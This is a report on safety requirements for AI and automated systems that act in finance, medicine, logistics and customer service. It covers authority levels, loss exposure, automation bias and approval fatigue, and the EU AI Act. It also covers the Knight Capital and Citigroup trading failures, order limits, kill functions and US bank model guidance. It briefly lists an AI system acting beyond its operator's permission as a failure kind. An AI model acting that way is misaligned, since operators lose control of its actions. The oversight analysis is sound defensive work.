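# Safety requirements for AI that acts in medicine, logistics, finance and customer service

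## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use AI in two ways. In advisory use, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides and acts. In acting use, the system's output takes effect unless something stops it. For example, a trading program sends the order, a driverless car pulls out into traffic, a pump delivers the dose, or a support agent credits the customer's card. A credit model that advises loan officers becomes an acting system once the bank lets its score release the money.

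Exchanges, factories and hospitals have run automated equipment for decades, since before modern AI. Many of the safety rules that now apply to AI systems were first written in response to failures of conventional automation, meaning programs that follow fixed instructions and don't learn from data. Removing a person from the process causes many of the same problems with AI as with conventional automation.

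### Four degrees of authority

A system's authority is the set of actions that its operator permits and its technical access makes possible. A shop's written policy may cap refunds at $200, but if the software's payment account can send $2,000, the policy alone will not stop a refund above $200.

Suppose that an online shop brings in an AI system to handle refund requests. The shop can give it any of four degrees of authority:

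1. Advice. The system reads the request and the order record and recommends a refund or a refusal. An employee decides, and makes the payment in a separate program.
2. Action after approval. The system prepares the payment and an employee presses a button to release it.
3. Action with a chance to veto. The system announces the payment and sends it after half an hour unless an employee cancels it.
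4. Action without review. The system pays at once. Employees can read a log afterwards.

When the employee is at lunch, no money moves under advice or approval, but it moves on schedule under the veto arrangement. With a veto, the shop is therefore letting the AI system act, even though a person still formally has the final say.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this sort back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment at a distance. The levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use are a later example. For AI agents (systems that carry out several steps toward a goal with software tools), Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent asks the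 approver for approval only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets an action that needs consent, so the approver sees less than the name suggests. The observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Few real systems have one level of authority for everything they do. The shop might let the software pay refunds under $50 without review, require approval for larger ones and leave cases of suspected fraud to staff. So it is more useful to ask what authority a system has over each kind of action than to grade the system as a whole.

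### What the person supplied

The employee who used to pay the refunds did several jobs at once, some of which nobody had ever written down.

When an AI system only recommends a refund, the employee who pays it provides an independent check. The employee opens the order record and might notice that the customer has already had the money back. A wrong refund therefore requires both the system and the employee to fail, and they tend to fail for different reasons. When the system also pays the refund, its failure alone is enough to cause a wrong payment.

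The employee's slow pace also limited the number of mistakes. Someone who needs three minutes for each refund can make at most twenty wrong ones in an hour. No manager chose that pace as a safety measure, but it worked as one, and it is lost when an AI system replaces the employee.

Local knowledge is harder to replace because much of it is never recorded. Staff may know that last week's price list had a misprint, or that a courier's van burned out on Tuesday and forty claims for missing parcels are therefore genuine. Software with access only to order records may mistake those claims for the work of a fraud ring.

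Finally, the employee who made the payment was plainly responsible for it. It carried the employee's name, and a manager could ask why it had gone out. When an AI system makes the payment, the vendor that built the system, the team that connected it to the payment account, the team that wrote the refund policy and the manager who approved the project can each blame the others.

### How large the loss can grow

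A simple formula gives the exposure, the loss to expect before anyone halts a faulty system:

loss = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × share wrong × harm per wrong action

In an example with invented numbers, the refund system makes 10 refunds a minute, 1 in 20 is wrong, and each wrong refund costs the shop $80. If staff notice the problem after six hours, the system has made 3,600 refunds, 180 of them wrong, and the shop has lost $14,400. If they notice after 10 minutes, it has made 100 refunds, 5 of them wrong, and the loss is $400. Noticing earlier cuts the loss by about 97% with no change in accuracy, whereas halving the error rate would cut it by half.

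If an employee reviews each refund before it is paid and catches 9 in 10 errors, 18 wrong refunds get through over the same six hours, and the loss falls to $1,440.

In this formula, the share of actions that are wrong during a failure can be far higher than on an ordinary day. If a faulty update makes the system pay every request it should refuse and refuse every request it should pay, a long record of 95% accuracy does not predict the damage. If all 3,600 payments are wrong, the six-hour loss is $288,000. The formula also assumes that harm builds up action by action, so that stopping early prevents most of it. This is true of refunds, which a shop can often recover, but not of cases where a single action causes all the harm, as one wrong dose may. Stopping the system after such an action is too late. The only safeguard that helps is a pre-action limit, an automatic check outside the component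 that decides, which blocks an action before it takes effect.

### Why reviewers catch fewer errors than they should

At 10 refunds a minute for six hours, the reviewer has only six seconds to check each one, so it is optimistic to expect them to catch nine errors in ten. If they catch half, the loss is $7,200.

The main cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is a low-stakes task, and the report notes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.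 But the finding about effort applies directly to the refund screen, where approving takes one click and objecting means opening the order record and writing a reason.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects further reasons from automation research why human oversight can weaken. People who answer one approval request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. People who see the machine's answer before forming their own drift toward it. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers turn to shortcuts. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents, for example, took an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it would do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine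 does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. The paper even argues that oversight, as companies now arrange it, wears down the people who provide it. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming. It gives good reason to expect the catch rate to fall over time, but doesn't show how far it would fall at the shop.

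The decline can also go unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review and checking becomes a reflex, and warns that this can happen long before a failure gets through. Until then the records look perfect, because every refund has an approval. The shop could test for this decline by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

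Many organisations nonetheless rely on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that planned its staffing from accuracy alone could therefore hire about a quarter fewer reviewers than it needs.

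### Hard requirements and performance targets

A performance target, such as "at least 95% of refunds are correct", describes an average over many actions, and a company can trade it against cost or speed. A hard requirement is a property that must hold before the system may operate, however good its average performance. Hard requirements for a refund system could include "no refund exceeds what the customer paid" and "any shift manager can halt all payments within a minute". A system that is right 99% of the time still fails the second requirement if it has no way to halt payments.

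Targets and rules also need different evidence. The shop can check a target by counting results in a sample of past refunds. To check the rule about halting payments, someone has to halt them on a busy day and time how long it takes. A person or an automatic trigger may operate the stop control that halts payments. The system then needs a safe state, which is the condition it falls back to when it cannot continue. Refund requests can easily wait in a queue for staff. A car in moving traffic or a patient who depends on a pump cannot simply wait, so the designer must find a safe state that does less harm than carrying on.

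Six kinds of failure recur across finance, fleets, medicine and customer service, and most hard requirements answer one of them:

- Runaway action: the system repeats a harmful action at machine speed before anyone stops it.
- Overloaded handover: the system passes more cases to people than they can take, often all at once. (Handover means passing a case to a person because the system is unsure, barred from deciding, or asked to do so.)
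- Common-cause failure: many units fail together because they share a component, a rule or a circumstance.
- Unsafe fallback: the condition the system retreats to is itself dangerous.
- Action beyond authority: the system does or promises something that its operator never permitted.
- Unnoticed change: a new version, a new setting or a shift in the incoming data alters the system's behaviour, and nobody checks it again.

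### Who checks

An assurance regime is the set of rules and evidence that outsiders use to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. Each sector has its own. In finance, supervisors set rules on the controls firms must keep and examine the firms, which do most of the testing themselves. Driverless cars in California need state permits, and the state's 2026 rules add a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of warehouse robots assess their machines against machinery law and technical standards, while workplace inspectors oversee how employers use them. Medicine has the heaviest checks before sale. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices in the United States, and in the European Union independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk ones. In medicine, whether software advises or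 acts can also determine whether it counts as a medical device. Customer service has almost no checks in advance, and courts and consumer authorities deal with an AI support agent after a customer complains.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies across all four sectors. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some, and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. It covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so automation that follows fixed rules can fall outside it, however much damage it could do.

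The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026, explain the two ways a system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first is that the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is that the system is intended for a use listed in an annex to the Act. Both depend on the intended purpose, as the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) describes it in instructions, contracts and advertising. A provider that markets a general-purpose system for every kind of task cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service alone.

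The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces in full, includes several uses from the sectors above:

- evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients
- deciding on people's eligibility for essential public benefits, including healthcare services
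- allocating tasks to workers on the basis of their individual behaviour or traits
- serving as a safety component in the management of road traffic

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems for emergency dispatch and triage as high-risk because they make decisions in situations highly critical to people's lives, health and property, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

No high-risk entry covers placing orders on an exchange or paying refunds. In its draft examples, the European Commission also leaves out systems that handle complaints after a loan decision, as long as they do not reassess the applicant's credit. It leaves out systems that extend margin credit, which clients borrow against securities they already own, as well. Software that prices a health insurance policy is high-risk, but the insurance entry does not cover software that checks whether a patient's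 claim is valid and how much to pay.

The Act therefore classifies a system mainly by whether its use is on the high-risk list, not by whether it advises or acts. In the same draft examples, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, and so is one that decides on social benefits by itself. A chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant is also high-risk, because its answers shape the decision. The degree of influence matters only when it is low. A listed system can avoid the high-risk class if, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS describes the exception, it does not significantly affect the outcome. A refund system that pays thousands of people without review is not high-risk, because refunds are not on the list.

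On the product route, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. The amendment also moved machinery, including warehouse robots, from direct regulation under the Act to the sector's own law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under both the Act and device law, and a single assessment under device law covers the AI requirements too.

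The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the context and the level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system only recommends.

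The duty is incomplete when measured against the exposure formula. Article 14 requires a stop control but doesn't specify how quickly it must work or how many decisions one overseer may handle in an hour. The requirement that two people separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, because the bias grows with workload and effort. The refund reviewer with six seconds per case could know about the bias and still miss half the errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

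None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards that providers could follow to count as complying. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

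The European Parliament and Council also exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could run it for years without meeting the oversight duty. AKOS points out that the postponement does not cover the transparency duties of providers whose systems deal directly with people. If the shop's refund system chats with customers, its provider has had a duty since 2 August 2026 to make clear that they are talking to a machine.

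## Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the limits now placed on automated orders

For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a stockbroker based in New Jersey, bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. Knight lost more than $460 million. The program was conventional automation, not AI, but it had the highest degree of authority, because its orders went to the exchanges without human review.

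Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares at the time. The fullest account of the morning of the loss is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

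The program, SMARS, was an order router. Other systems at Knight passed it a customer's order, called the parent order, and the router sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges, depending on how many shares were available there. Such a router must stop sending child orders once they have bought all the shares the customer wanted.

The fault behind the 2012 loss began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter tracked the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, but Knight did not retest the function and so did not notice.

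In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router which code to run. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. From 27 July its technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and none did.

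On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the flag to start Power Peg there too.

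The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second, with an average of only 100 shares per trade. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

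### The checks that were missing

The simplest check Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight checked for erroneous orders at several earlier points, including the customer interface and the order management system. Those checks correctly passed the 212 orders, which contained no errors. The error arose inside the router, after the last check. A price cap limited how far child orders could stray from the best price on offer, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, as these were.

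Knight's unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit. The firm's financial limits were not automatically linked to order entry, so the router kept trading, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

Knight relied on people to watch its main risk monitor, PMON, which displayed positions only after the trades had happened. Senior staff saw positions building up in one account as the market opened. But PMON raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so viewers had to know them. Its figures also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, it was hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

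Knight had a warning before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

Knight also had no procedure for responding to incidents. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the exchanges. The time until someone stopped the system was the only factor in the exposure formula that staff could still control, and each minute cost about $10 million on average. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault, but they tried to repair it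 by removing the new code, based on a wrong diagnosis.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after trading began on Monday. The firm changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too. Its compliance reviews also missed this risk, because they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

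### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 demands

Knight broke a rule that was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It targeted naked access, in which brokers let customers' programs send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the problem takes two minutes to detect, the program will have placed $720 million of orders.

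The rule requires brokers to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates, whether one at a time or over a short period
- block orders that break trading rules or involve securities the customer may not trade
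- keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC treated this as a separate violation.

Brokers must apply the financial limits before an order reaches the market. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades and cut off a program's access once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused and requires brokers to count orders as they send them, because a fast program can build up a large exposure in orders before the first trades are reported back.

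Knight's case shows why the check for erroneous orders belongs at the last point before the exchange, since a check can only catch errors made before the order reaches it. Knight's earlier checks could not catch the errors of a router that turned good orders into bad ones, so the SEC faulted the firm for having no adequate control immediately before the market. The same reasoning applies to any system that takes actions. If a support agent's software checks a refund request and a later component calculates the amount and sends the payment, the refund limit has to come after that component.

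The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It may buy the software from someone else, but only the broker, not the customer, may adjust the financial limits during trading, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Under the same guidance, the rule covers orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a computer. The checks must be automatic unless a person handles the order by hand from start to finish. The rule therefore already applies to an AI system that trades through a US broker, although it was not written with AI in mind.

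### The EU's limits and the kill function

EU law sets out the individual limits in more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), generally known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 lists the limits, and Article 12 adds a stop control called the kill function. The last column of the table applies each of these controls to Knight's figures.

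| Control | What it does | Against a failure like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Weak until prices have moved a long way |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks single orders that are unusually large | Useless, as the average trade was about 100 shares |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations sent | Strong, as the router sent millions of orders |
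| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeats until a designated person re-enables it | Strong |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once | Strong if someone uses it early |

Limits on single orders would have done little to prevent Knight's loss, because each order looked normal and only the repetition was abnormal. The throttle is the most direct safeguard against runaway action. It shuts the system off without any judgement about whether the trades make sense, and the system stays off until a person turns it back on.

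The kill function cancels orders that are still waiting. Knight's loss came from completed trades, which the function cannot reverse. RTS 6 therefore also requires a plan for managing the remaining positions, and the firm must be able to shut down its system without causing disorderly trading. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. Knight's staff had no such overview of the positions building up in their internal account.

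Monitoring backs up these limits, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's rate, about 7,400 trades would go through in that time, and a person would still have to read the alert and act on it.

Other articles address unnoticed changes, the failure that began at Knight in 2005. A person named by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record who made each change and who approved it, and must test away from the live system. It must also limit how many securities a new algorithm can trade, on how many exchanges, and how many orders it can send, so that any mistake has only a small effect at first.

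### How a Citigroup trader clicked through the warnings

Citigroup's London securities firm had several of these controls in 2022, but a typing error still reached the market. The two British regulators that fined the firm, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each published a detailed account titled *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, worth about $7,684 each, and generated sell orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total. The trader did check the total. But the data feed that supplied the index price was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the screen showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader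 expected apart from the minus sign.

A warning box with 711 lines then opened. It mixed hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, with soft blocks, which a trader can. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the system did not require anyone to scroll. One soft block had a threshold of $100 million for the value of the whole basket. It was triggered, but because of the missing data its message showed only that the system could not find the value. According to the PRA, that message was at the bottom of the list. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A second box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

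The FCA traced what happened to the orders:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by soft blocks | 0 | $0 |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's own checks | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

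The damage was far smaller than these sums because the algorithm spread its sales over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after the first warning. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The staff who were supposed to catch such errors did not. The team that usually monitored these orders was on leave. The colleagues covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders, and spent part of the time calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

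The trader did not read the warnings, but after a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that the warning box appeared frequently because of data and price-limit problems. Such frequent warnings lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Three months before that incident, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Both regulators concluded that the main missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled all 349 orders, whatever the trader clicked.

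Citigroup also had a runaway order in May 2021. One client's order for a single stock set off 1,066,493 child orders, at about 600 a second, before staff cancelled it. The exchange discovered the problem. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check in its router because another system already performed it, and a software bug had disabled the control against duplicate child orders at the same time. The monitoring teams didn't notice because the disabled control sent no alerts. A firm therefore has to test its order limits as well as its trading algorithms after every change, by sending orders that the limits should block.

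### What ESMA added in 2026

A flash crash on the Nordic exchanges in 2022 led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, to review how firms use their limits. Most firms had them, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA published the resulting guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, on 26 February 2026. It is not binding, as ESMA (2026) noted in its announcement, but national supervisors can use it when they examine firms.

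Under the briefing, firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well. A block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must also be unable to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Raising a limit requires a review that involves risk and compliance staff. A soft block should have a lower threshold, so that it warns the trader before the hard block stops the order. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order details again. Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. Retyping the order would have given the trader another chance to notice that 58 million was in the wrong field.

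ESMA also asks firms to apply their value and volume limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the parent. The stated purpose is to avoid loops in the executing algorithm. Knight did not make this comparison. Doing so would have halted each of the 212 orders once it was complete.

The briefing defines algorithmic trading broadly. EU law describes it as trading in which a computer algorithm sets details of an order "with limited or no human intervention". ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm has determined the timing, price or quantity of an order, or whether to place it at all, even when a trader must approve the order before it goes out. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

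ESMA draws its line between two of the four degrees of authority, advice and action after approval. This is stricter than the distinction between advisory and acting use would suggest, since under approval a person still releases every order. The Citigroup trade supports ESMA's choice, because a person approved those orders twice without stopping any of them.

ESMA describes how some firms already use an AI model, such as a neural network or a generative model, to produce trading signals that a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no person involved. Firms should set their limits to account for the full range of possible signals, including those from systems that can give different answers to the same input. ESMA considers it good practice to test again after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.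 Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains responsible and must be able to suspend trading without the vendor's consent.

Limits on orders suit AI systems well because they work without anyone having to understand the decision behind an order. A message limit works the same way whether the messages come from a neural network or from forgotten code, so it also doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. A model that steadily makes poor trades of normal size at a normal pace will pass the checks on single orders and on speed, and only the limits on total exposure will eventually stop it.

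### Are fixed limits too tight or too loose?

Trading firms have objected to fixed limits since the SEC first proposed them. Some told the SEC that a filter for duplicate orders would reject orders that only looked like duplicates. Others pointed out that firms using certain strategies place many orders and expect few to go through, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk and restrict normal trading.

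The SEC accepted part of this. Brokers may count unexecuted orders at less than full value if they use a reasonable model to estimate how many are likely to be executed, and they may adapt the duplicate filter to each customer's habits. But the limits can still block orders that are well within a customer's total credit. In one of the SEC's examples, a broker splits a customer's $1 million credit limit equally among five exchanges, which allows $200,000 on each. If the customer wants to place $300,000 of orders on one exchange and nothing on the others, the broker must block part of them.

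Blocking a good order usually delays it. Under RTS 6, a firm can still submit a blocked order in exceptional cases if the risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. The delay can be expensive when prices are moving fast, for instance if the order was meant to protect the firm against a loss, but it still costs little compared with 45 minutes of trading like Knight's.

There is better evidence for the opposite complaint, that firms set their limits too loosely to help. Citigroup's hard block on each stock was set at $2 billion, so $196 billion of orders could pass it in pieces. The firm cut it to $250 million three days later. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error, when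 the firm returned it to 5%. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FindKnowDo's summary of the latest findings of the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists other firms that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

A loose limit can still prevent the worst outcomes, because runaway errors tend to be far larger than normal activity. Even if Knight had raised its $2 million account limit to $200 million, linking it to the router would have stopped trading at about 3% of the position the firm built up. New York's $4 billion limit was far above the intended $58 million trade, but the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. Smaller errors do pass under such limits, so firms also need tighter limits on single orders, running totals and speed.

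The pandemic example also shows that a sound limit can fail over time. Staff loosened it for a good reason but had no date for reviewing the change. ESMA now expects firms to justify their limits with data, recalibrate them regularly and count how often each one is triggered. Firms can use these counts to find limits that block ordinary business every day. A limit that has never blocked anything may be well set or far too high, and a firm can find out which by testing it with an order it should stop.

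## The 2026 US bank guidance on models, which leaves out AI agents

An order limit can stop a program from trading too much, but it doesn't test whether the program's decisions are good. US banks address this through model risk management, a set of practices for checking the statistical models behind their loans, trades and capital. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped these practices since 2011. The three are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, the regulators' term for AI agents.

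### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. The bank lists the model in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing. The developers write down what the model is for, since data and tests that suit one purpose may not suit another. For instance, a model built on credit card customers may be badly wrong about small firms.

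Validators then test the model, usually before its first use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides their work into three parts: examining the design and its assumptions, comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and continuing to check the model as customers, products and markets change. If the model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank looks for the cause and may recalibrate or rebuild the model.

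The validators need enough independence from the developers to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The regulators call this "effective challenge". Changing a model or using it for a new purpose can call for new validation. A bank that wants to apply its default model to a different kind of loan should consider fresh analysis and check whether its existing controls still suit the risk.

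All this suits models whose outputs inform a decision. Under SR 26-2, a model turns data into "quantitative estimates", and harm may come from the decisions people or systems make with them. Some of those decisions are automated. For example, a bank's system can decline a card payment because of a fraud score, without human review. But the bank has fixed that action in advance, so validators can test the score and the threshold that triggers it. An agent, by contrast, chooses which action to take and may take several in a row.

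### What SR 26-2 changed

The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, applied to more kinds of software and more banks.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods, and not simple arithmetic or rule-based software without such theory |
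| Which banks | Banks of all sizes under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | Each model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, its method and how much it changes |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built the model nor use it | People with enough expertise and independence, however the bank organises them |

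Smaller banks may still find the guidance relevant if they rely heavily on complex models.

The amount of checking now depends on a model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on its output) and purpose. A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages would get thorough validation. A bank might only list a model that forecasts branch visits and watch for changes that would make it more material. Banks should also look at their models together to catch common-cause failures from shared data or assumptions.

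SR 26-2 is not binding, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The regulators can still act if poor control of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the agency's examiner handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

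### What the footnote leaves out

The regulators say they excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices guide the controls for any tool that SR 26-2 does not cover, but do not list those controls. The guidance still covers other AI, so a neural network that estimates default risk counts as a model if it is neither generative nor agentic.

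The new definition also leaves out most rule-based software, so it would not cover a bank's order router that worked like Knight Capital's. SR 26-2 covers software that produces estimates. By excluding AI agents and most rule-based software, it leaves out much of the software that takes actions.

In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, published by the Financial Express in June, describes written and verbal exchanges in which officials tried to learn directly from banks how they use AI, without yet prescribing anything. The last public request for information was in 2021, when the FDIC and four other agencies asked financial institutions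 how they used and controlled AI, including how a lender can identify its reasons for refusing credit when AI is involved.

### An agent that changes repayment plans

A bank gives an AI agent the job of helping borrowers who have fallen behind on personal loans. The agent reads a borrower's account, gets an estimate of what the borrower can afford, chooses a new repayment plan and enters it in the loan system. (The bank and its numbers are invented.)

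One borrower owes $6,000 at 1% interest a month and could not keep up payments of $300. The affordability model estimates that the borrower can spare $180. Validators can check such estimates against what similar borrowers later managed to pay. Suppose the estimate is right, and the agent cuts the payment to $180.

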